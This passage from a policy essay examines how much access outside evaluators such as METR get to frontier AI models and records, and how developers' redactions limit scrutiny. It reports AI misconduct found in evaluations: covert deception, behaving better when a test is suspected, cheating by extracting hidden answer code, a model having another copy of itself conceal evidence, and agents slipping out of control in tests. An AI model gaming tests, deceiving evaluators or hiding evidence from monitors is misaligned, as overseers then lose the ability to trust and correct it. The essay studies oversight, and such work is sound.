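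This is the nearest thing in the GPT-5 evaluations to a controlled comparison of access. An evaluator with only the release version would have reported a deception rate of 4 per cent, which may well be accurate for that version in those tests. But it would have been wrong to conclude that the underlying model was just as honest, because the helpful-only version was deceptive seven times as often. This suggests that the low figure depends heavily on later training, though OpenAI's summary doesn't establish that refusal training was the only difference between the two versions.

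Apollo could also request a limited amount of GPT-5's reasoning, and these traces made the 4 per cent less reassuring. The model often considered what a typical evaluation looks like or what the grader wanted. It did so less often in the runs where it took a covert action, so it may have behaved better partly because it thought it was being tested. This is only a correlation, and the model still often acted deceptively after considering that it might be in a test. But without the traces, an evaluator would have had less reason to doubt that the model would behave as well in ordinary use.

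### When a test stops measuring anything

More access doesn't always produce a more precise answer. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR could see the model's raw reasoning and test a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

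| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

An evaluator who scored only the finished work would have counted the undetected cheating as success and could have reported a very large increase in ability. An evaluator might still catch some cheating from the model's actions without seeing its reasoning, so the table doesn't measure the value of the reasoning traces alone. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far more capable than its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The failure of its own test therefore made METR more dependent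 on the developer.

METR was also reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving and that the company had shared the incidents. In one, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said evaluators can't settle this with a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

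Even excellent access to a model can come too late. METR observed that if it had found a serious danger in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed, because the danger would have included the company's own use of the model and the theft of its weights.

### Who decides

Developers mostly decide what assessors see, because they choose whether to invite an evaluator and on what terms. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

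Some terms have been better, though a later publication doesn't necessarily mean a later agreement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the final text, though they could redact non-public information about themselves. Any company could leave without METR disclosing it, at any point before the company approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the project and which redactions it resisted.

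The public also can't easily find out which evaluators a developer has turned away. In a post about its confidentiality rules, METR lists "confirming we don't have access to something" as a slip for staff to avoid, because it gives information away by exclusion. The rule is sensible for an organisation that handles several companies' secrets, but it probably leaves the public record with more about the access evaluators got than about the access they didn't get.

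The European Union has tried to limit developers' discretion. Its Code of Practice asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Access can be appropriate because it follows best practice, matches the state of the art, or is more innovative still. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently. They also note that meeting one of the first two standards isn't necessarily enough to comply.

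The code defines "best practice" partly by what model providers accept among themselves. This is a weakness, because the standard could fall if every developer gave evaluators very little access. The code is firmer on time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 would be about a week too short.

Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any frontier developer had given evaluators more than 20 business days, or more detail about training data than AL1 requires. They worked from public information, so they may have missed private arrangements. They still think developers can provide AL2, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. Some companies have already offered parts of it, including fine-tuning and output probabilities. OpenAI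 and Anthropic have also let British and American government testers examine several versions of their safety filters.

### The White House and the British testers

In 2026 the US government began to decide who could use some new models. In June OpenAI restricted the release of a model at the Trump administration's request, and Anthropic announced that it had the administration's approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In September the White House reportedly intervened in an ally's safety testing.

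On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An unnamed senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

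Anthropic had already withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from the institute. It announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. On 22 September, two days before the Politico story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the hold as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI declined to comment, so its response to the request is unclear.

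The stated reason makes sense for a model that is very good at finding security flaws, because American agencies would want to repair their own systems before anyone else had the model. It is less convincing once the model is on sale, because a foreign attacker can then become a customer too. The institute can also test the product as a customer, but with the safeguards on, which is a poor way to measure dangerous capabilities.

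The hold was brief. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, covered the reversal, which the Telegraph had reported on 11 October. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access and that the UK had worked closely with the US to secure this. He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

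The account of the White House's motives depends mostly on unnamed officials, though Anthropic's announcement confirms that it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. If the reports are right, the US government deliberately kept British testers from learning about new models for a time. That isn't evidence that it wanted to hide a danger, and it may have learned much from its own tests. But there was no second opinion before release from the British body, which Bloomberg calls the best-funded government organisation regularly testing frontier models.

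### The price of wider access

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators more access. An evaluator could leak a list of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, or misuse a helpful-only version. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and access to its internals could in some cases help someone reconstruct part of the model. Evaluators who work with several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another.

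Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run their analyses through a controlled connection, or invite them to work on site. It can also limit evaluators to temporary accounts that open only the files they need, record what they do, and divide the most sensitive work among several people. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to a few members of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise records that are too sensitive to share directly.

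Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks as well. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses. But a developer has to trust that the evaluator follows these measures, much as METR had to trust OpenAI's answers about training.

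More technical remedies would reduce the need for trust on both sides. One example is a *secure enclave*, a protected computing environment where an evaluator could analyse a model without being able to copy it. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. Existing enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

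Access also takes up the developer's staff time, because someone has to prepare it, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a launch. A standard contract and a single contact person would help. A longer evaluation can also delay a release, or end with a verdict on a version that the developer has since changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, with a new review after any major change.

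Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh these costs, since companies already pay for outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is weak because a company may gain a lot of credibility from a week of black-box testing and very little more from a month of white-box testing. The public has more to gain from the extra three weeks than the company does, which is a reason to set minimum access by law or by contract with government buyers.

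## Assessments made inside the companies

Evaluators need the developer's own records to answer some questions about frontier AI, however good their access to the model. One is how much AI already speeds up building better AI. If the effect is large, new models will arrive faster and assessors will have less time to examine each one. METR spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic trying to measure this effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions but lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

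### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

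METR called the access unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes measurements from the main stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

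*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) describes another useful record, the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz explains that the internal models' scores make it hard to argue that there was a single jump, with the model Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

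Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, but it presumably still has figures that outsiders lack.

Accounts differ on whether METR could use unreleased models. Brinsa says that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the models. But on 1 September, during the eleven weeks, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, for which it had ten business days of access. In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The work Brinsa describes was probably separate from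 both. If so, the acceleration estimate is based on scores that Anthropic recorded, and METR didn't rerun the tests behind them.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### About twice the old pace

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because METR is unsure how far benchmark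 gains carry over to other work.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can still track progress after models have mastered the easier ones. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

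That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models. The same scores would also mean faster recent progress if the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than METR assumed, and slower progress if they are closer together. Under other assumptions about difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A year at Anthropic could therefore have brought as much progress as 13 to 35 months at the old pace.

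When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share.

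### What readers can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

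Readers can follow the benchmark argument and dispute its assumptions, but they can't rerun the internal models. They have much less evidence for judging the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, because METR weighed competing explanations partly using evidence that readers can't see. They also can't check how long the acceleration might last. Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

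He also infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. It may, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. METR's overall estimate is close to the public benchmark figure, perhaps because the hidden evidence agreed with that figure or because it outweighed reasons for doubt such as the 1.4. METR could have resolved this by publishing one estimate based on the public evidence and another based on everything it saw. The difference would have shown how much the hidden evidence changed METR's estimate without revealing what that evidence was.

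### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

During the same months, METR was also reviewing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Updates* page lists a review, published on 20 October, of the section on misalignment. Another section covered AI that speeds up AI research. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, in which, Brinsa reports, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

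METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator showed an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was true if the central estimate was right, but it would also have been true if the estimate had been 1.2, so a member of parliament who read it would have had no reason to think that Anthropic's own estimate was so close to two.

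Anthropic published some of its doubts. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company had lowered its confidence in the statement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The public report was also unusually full. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had started out sceptical of such reports, but that this one, at 186 pages, revealed a lot that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming. He judged it favourably on the assumption that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

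The usual arguments for secrecy don't explain the difference in wording, because a rival learns no technique from the words "roughly two". The private wording has since become public, even though Anthropic had the right to redact METR's reviews. The public got the more reassuring version, but comparing the two doesn't show why. Its writer may simply have given more weight to the view that the estimate was too high.

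METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

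In May, METR (2026) had already found that the same section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

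People use "a factor of 2" for different quantities, which causes some of the confusion. Anthropic was comparing its research with what it could do without AI, while METR's main estimate compares recent progress with earlier progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated a third quantity, the total effective output of each researcher. He used Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, each researcher's output had more than doubled, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

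| Figure | What it measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 | How much faster staff feel they work with the best internal model | Informal polls of Anthropic staff |
| More than 2 | Growth in each researcher's output | Kwa's calculation from public figures |
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's research compared with the same work without AI | Anthropic's public report, August 2026 |
| 1.9 | Recent growth in benchmark scores compared with earlier growth | METR's analysis of AECI |
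| About 2 | Recent improvement on well-specified tasks compared with earlier improvement | Everything METR saw |

METR's figures can be converted roughly into Anthropic's measure. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes the work 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. If the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives 3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.14. METR's central estimate for October is therefore compatible with what Anthropic said publicly in August, but the high end of its range isn't. Narrowing this down would require the redacted measures.

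### A question from Parliament

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. The committee asked about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December.

White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White said the redactions had removed confidential information that was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers, so Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

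White openly acknowledged the downside of refusing but offered the committee no alternative, such as a confidential briefing or letting someone the committee trusted read the material. Select committees can take evidence in private, so sharing material with one need not mean publishing it. They can also formally order people to produce documents, but Parliament has no dependable way to punish a refusal, especially by a company based abroad.

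White also pointed to proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". In early December Amodei set out five principles that he thought AI safety laws should follow, one of which would limit how fast recursive self-improvement may go. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would have to measure the speed, and would probably need some of the evidence that Anthropic had just declined to show the committee. The company's proposal therefore implies that at least some officials should see that evidence.

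### Who may cut, and who may say so

METR's terms for publishing its work have changed several times in a little over a year. In October 2025 Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether the company's models might sabotage work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read the full text, and it summarised what Anthropic had redacted. In both cases Anthropic redacted its own report, and METR read the hidden parts on the public's behalf.

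This arrangement doesn't cover evidence that the developer never puts in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the February report. That report relied substantially on non-public tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, and METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they may never notice that evidence is missing when the report only summarises it.

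METR showed the companies a draft of its four-company report of May 2026 a week before publication. They could comment but had no right to approve the text. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without notice. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

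Assessors' control over the text did not become standard after that. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests that METR wrote for Anthropic's system card. METR approved the final version and disclosed the arrangement at the top of its post.

| Work | What the developer could do | What METR told readers | Who controlled METR's text |
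|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage reviews, October 2025 and March 2026 | Redact its own risk report | Its view or summary of the redactions | METR wrote a separate review |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Redact non-public information about itself | Which redactions it thought highly relevant | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Refuse approval | That OpenAI had to approve the post | METR, subject to approval |
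| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Edit the summary | That Anthropic could edit it | Both |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them | METR, except for the redactions |

On 14 October METR published the principles it used for the acceleration assessment. METR controls its methods and conclusions. The company may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that it did so and say whether the findings depend on the redacted material. The company can therefore still remove the information that supports a conclusion, though not secretly, and it decides what is too sensitive to publish.

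These principles appeared during a dispute about publication. Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies were worried about trade secrets. The talks were still under way, so the story describes what the companies had asked for, not necessarily what they got.

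Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company could not veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it could still require redactions, as EconoTimes stressed. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, by its account, companies pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge and still redact most of an evaluator's evidence, so the details of each contract matter.

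### The argument over secrets

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold a method for making a weapon or breaking into a computer, but a much weaker reason to withhold an estimate of how fast a company's research is moving. Anthropic gave other reasons for redacting METR's assessment.

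The commercial reason for redactions is legitimate. A developer may spend a great deal to learn which training methods work, and a rival could get that information free from an evaluator's report. If developers expected that to happen, they would show evaluators less. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report.

Anthropic's other reason is that the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, gave this reason for the redactions while acknowledging that they made METR's work harder to check. It is partly a safety argument, because anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should want fewer companies to know how to speed it up.

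This argument has no obvious limit. Someone familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. In a report about why a company's research sped up, the overlap may be nearly complete, because almost any informative detail might help another company do the same. Such secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell how much of the motive is safety.

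According to Reuters, the companies also feared that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These would reduce leaks, but employees may speak less freely while a colleague watches, and the ban would make it harder for one team to compare developers.

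Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR itself says that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify auditors with such ties. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, and a bank has no such power over its supervisors.

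The November report weakens part of this criticism. METR published a conclusion less reassuring than Anthropic's public wording, said that the company had redacted most of the best evidence, and disclosed a colleague's job offer. An evaluator trying only to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have done any of this. But the criticism about authority still applies. When Anthropic dropped the check on its computing power, METR could report the change but couldn't require the company to provide the figures.

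METR also uses the companies' models for free in its other research, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. This gives it a reason to hold back even if all its staff are honest, and readers can't see any criticisms it leaves out.

### Ways to check without publishing

The easiest improvement would be to describe redactions better. METR already says whether a conclusion depends on hidden evidence. It could also routinely say whether that evidence supports or weakens the conclusion, and give its estimate both with and without the evidence. The developer could state a reason for each redaction, so that readers would know whether it was meant to protect a training method or to avoid embarrassment. Readers still couldn't verify METR's judgement, but they would know how much they were taking on trust.

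A second reader with no stake in METR's work could do some of the verifying. This reader would see the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement, then publish a page on whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction was justified. Companies routinely share trade secrets under such agreements without losing legal protection. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, but a reader chosen by the company would have some of the weaknesses that Gyges sees in METR. The UK's AI Security Institute would be a better choice for Byrne's committee, because it already works with Anthropic on security and answers to the British government.

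A second reader is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous, as METR says much of this evidence is. Two competent people might look at the same internal measures and estimate speedups of 1.4 and 2.5 times. The public would then learn that "about twice as fast" depended heavily on who was judging. If the two agreed, METR's estimate would deserve more confidence.

Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives Anthropic an advantage today may be common knowledge in two years, and a forecast for a future model loses much of its value to rivals once the model is out. Late publication wouldn't help a parliament that has to act now, but it would let outsiders check METR's past judgements against the evidence behind them and decide how far to trust the next report.

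If a company refuses all of this, legislators can try to compel it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that Congress should want the full report and whatever else the company knows. Congress has far more leverage over an American company than a Commons committee does. But a subpoena can take months to enforce, and a trade secret is more likely to leak when more politicians and aides read it. Congress could reduce that risk by demanding a few specific items, such as the intermediate measures and the forecasts, and having a small technical staff read them at Anthropic's offices.

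## What international scientific reports say they cannot see

Few governments could send staff to a developer's offices to read its records. Most learn about frontier AI from international reports in which scientists summarise the available research. Two such reports appeared in 2026. Their writers couldn't make developers share anything, so information that developers keep out of the public record is likely to be missing from the reports too.

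The *International AI Safety Report* is the older of the two. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for it, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published in February. The British government commissioned the report, whose secretariat sits in the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

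The UN General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Minkara, of the United Nations Information Center in Washington, writes that they come from academia, business, civil society, government and international organisations. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, after about three months' work, and plans a comprehensive report for 2027.

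The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, which cites the Safety Report for some of its main claims about missing evidence. Agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation.

### What the panels can ask for

Both bodies synthesise existing research. Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Company reviewers can correct mistakes that outsiders would miss. But a reviewer who knows of an unpublished result that contradicts the draft can keep quiet without anyone else noticing.

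The UN Panel describes its mandate as synthesising and analysing existing research, and mentions no right to demand data. The General Assembly could hardly have granted one, since its resolutions generally don't bind governments, let alone companies. The United States has the most legal power over the leading developers, because most of them have their headquarters there, but it is not among the countries that nominated experts to advise on the Safety Report.

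Both bodies have strong rules against interference by governments. Members of the UN Panel promise not to accept instructions from any government or other source. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) adds that the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. These rules protect what the scientists write but don't affect what evidence they get to see. Climate scientists have less trouble getting evidence, since much of it comes from weather stations and satellites that public bodies run.

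### Seven gaps and the reasons for them

At the end of its Preliminary Report, the UN Panel lists seven "example areas" in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions.

| Gap | Reason given in the list |
|---|---|
| Whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across the economy | Forecasters make different assumptions, and current evidence covers existing tasks better than new products |
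| Effects on jobs | None beyond the limits of current research |
| How far AI could help private groups misuse biology and chemistry | None |
| Environmental costs | No standard way to measure and report them |
| Effects of the global supply chain | None beyond a need for more investigation |
| Whether governance instruments work | None |
| Effects on individuals and society | Existing evidence consists of snapshots and doesn't show effects building up over time |

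This list doesn't include company secrecy or lack of access. The UN Panel gives reasons for three of the gaps, all concerning assumptions or measurement. The environmental gap comes closest to involving secrecy, because companies would have to supply many of the missing reports, but the UN Panel doesn't point this out.

Elsewhere, the same document states more openly that government experts mainly receive the test data "that developers choose to share", and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also says that AI's economic effects will stay hard to measure unless developers give national statistical systems more access. The list of gaps includes productivity and jobs but doesn't give this reason. A minister who read only the list would conclude that economists need more time and money, and might never think of asking developers for data.

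The omission may not be deliberate. The UN Panel worked quickly and presented the seven gaps only as examples. Some gaps also have little to do with developers. For example, the UN Panel notes that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a November 2026 summary of the UN Panel's work, explains that countries can test how AI performs in their own languages with questions developed with native speakers. Researchers can do much of this testing with money and an ordinary account, so this gap is closer to undone science than to withheld evidence.

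### Which evidence comes from companies

Bengio and colleagues open the Safety Report with seven key developments since the previous edition. They attribute the evidence for one, on cyberattacks, to "security analyses by AI companies". Another is that companies added safeguards to new models because "pre-deployment testing" couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They don't say there who did the testing, which matters because a company that tests its own model also chooses the test. Specialists can trace the sources through the references, but many policymakers will read only the summary.

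The UN Panel is also inconsistent in how it handles company figures. In a footnote, it attributes a figure of nearly one billion weekly ChatGPT users to OpenAI and adds that no company publishes a total that is comparable across products. But in its main text, it writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, and cites only a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. It thus presents one company's claim about itself as a statement about the whole industry. "Reportedly" shows that the figure is second-hand, but not that it comes from a company that sells AI.

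The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named its sources more clearly in September, when it published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The brief's introductory web page, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, lists them as disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel also warned that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

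Two months later, California alleged that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the times it lost control of its agents in tests. If so, the UN Panel was looking for patterns in a minority of the incidents. Readers who know that the brief relied partly on company disclosures can make some allowance for this.

### What a confidence level leaves out

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-known system for expressing uncertainty in an international report. It rates its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", depending on how much good evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees. Where it can, it also expresses probability in defined terms, such as "likely" for at least 66 per cent.

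This works well if the missing evidence resembles the published evidence, but it can fail badly if someone chose what to publish. Suppose a panel had used journals alone to rate the older antidepressants that Turner's group studied. Only about half of the drugs' trials had succeeded, but because of selective publication, nearly every article reported success. Because the articles agreed, the panel would probably have expressed high confidence that the trials nearly always succeeded.

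A low rating can also mislead if readers take doubt about a danger as reassurance. The UN Panel guarded against this in September. It did not predict a severe loss of control over AI, but according to the press release, it also did not treat its uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

A confidence level describes only how sure a report's writers are, so a government cannot learn from it who has the missing evidence.

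### Smithson, Wynne and NUSAP

Scholars of ignorance have developed richer vocabularies than the IPCC's. *Ignorance and Uncertainty* (1989), by the psychologist Michael Smithson, divides ignorance into *error*, where someone's knowledge is distorted or incomplete, and *irrelevance*, where people ignore something. Incomplete knowledge may involve *uncertainty*, such as a vague statement or a known probability, or the *absence* of information. People may treat a subject as irrelevant because it seems off topic, it is taboo, or they think nobody could settle it.

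Smithson's terms help describe what a report leaves out altogether. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier, which made those subjects off topic. The General Assembly's resolution bars the UN Panel from covering military AI, which is close to what Smithson means by a taboo. Confidence ratings don't show either kind of omission, because they apply only to the findings a report makes.

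An assessor who used Smithson's categories would classify a redacted measurement as absent, just like one that nobody took. Smithson defines one person as ignorant from another's point of view if the first shows no awareness of something the second considers valid, but his categories don't record who those two people are.

The sociologist Brian Wynne proposed four terms in a 1992 paper. People face *risk* when they know the odds, and *uncertainty* when they know the main factors but not the odds. They are in *ignorance* when they don't know what they don't know. *Indeterminacy* means the outcome is open, often because it depends on what people will do. All four can apply to the same question.

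Wynne had studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where rain brought down fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. Government scientists expected the contamination to clear within weeks, based on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils. But the hills had acid, peaty soils, so the caesium kept getting into the grass, and restrictions on some farms lasted for years. This was ignorance in Wynne's sense, because the scientists didn't realise that their prediction depended on the type of soil.

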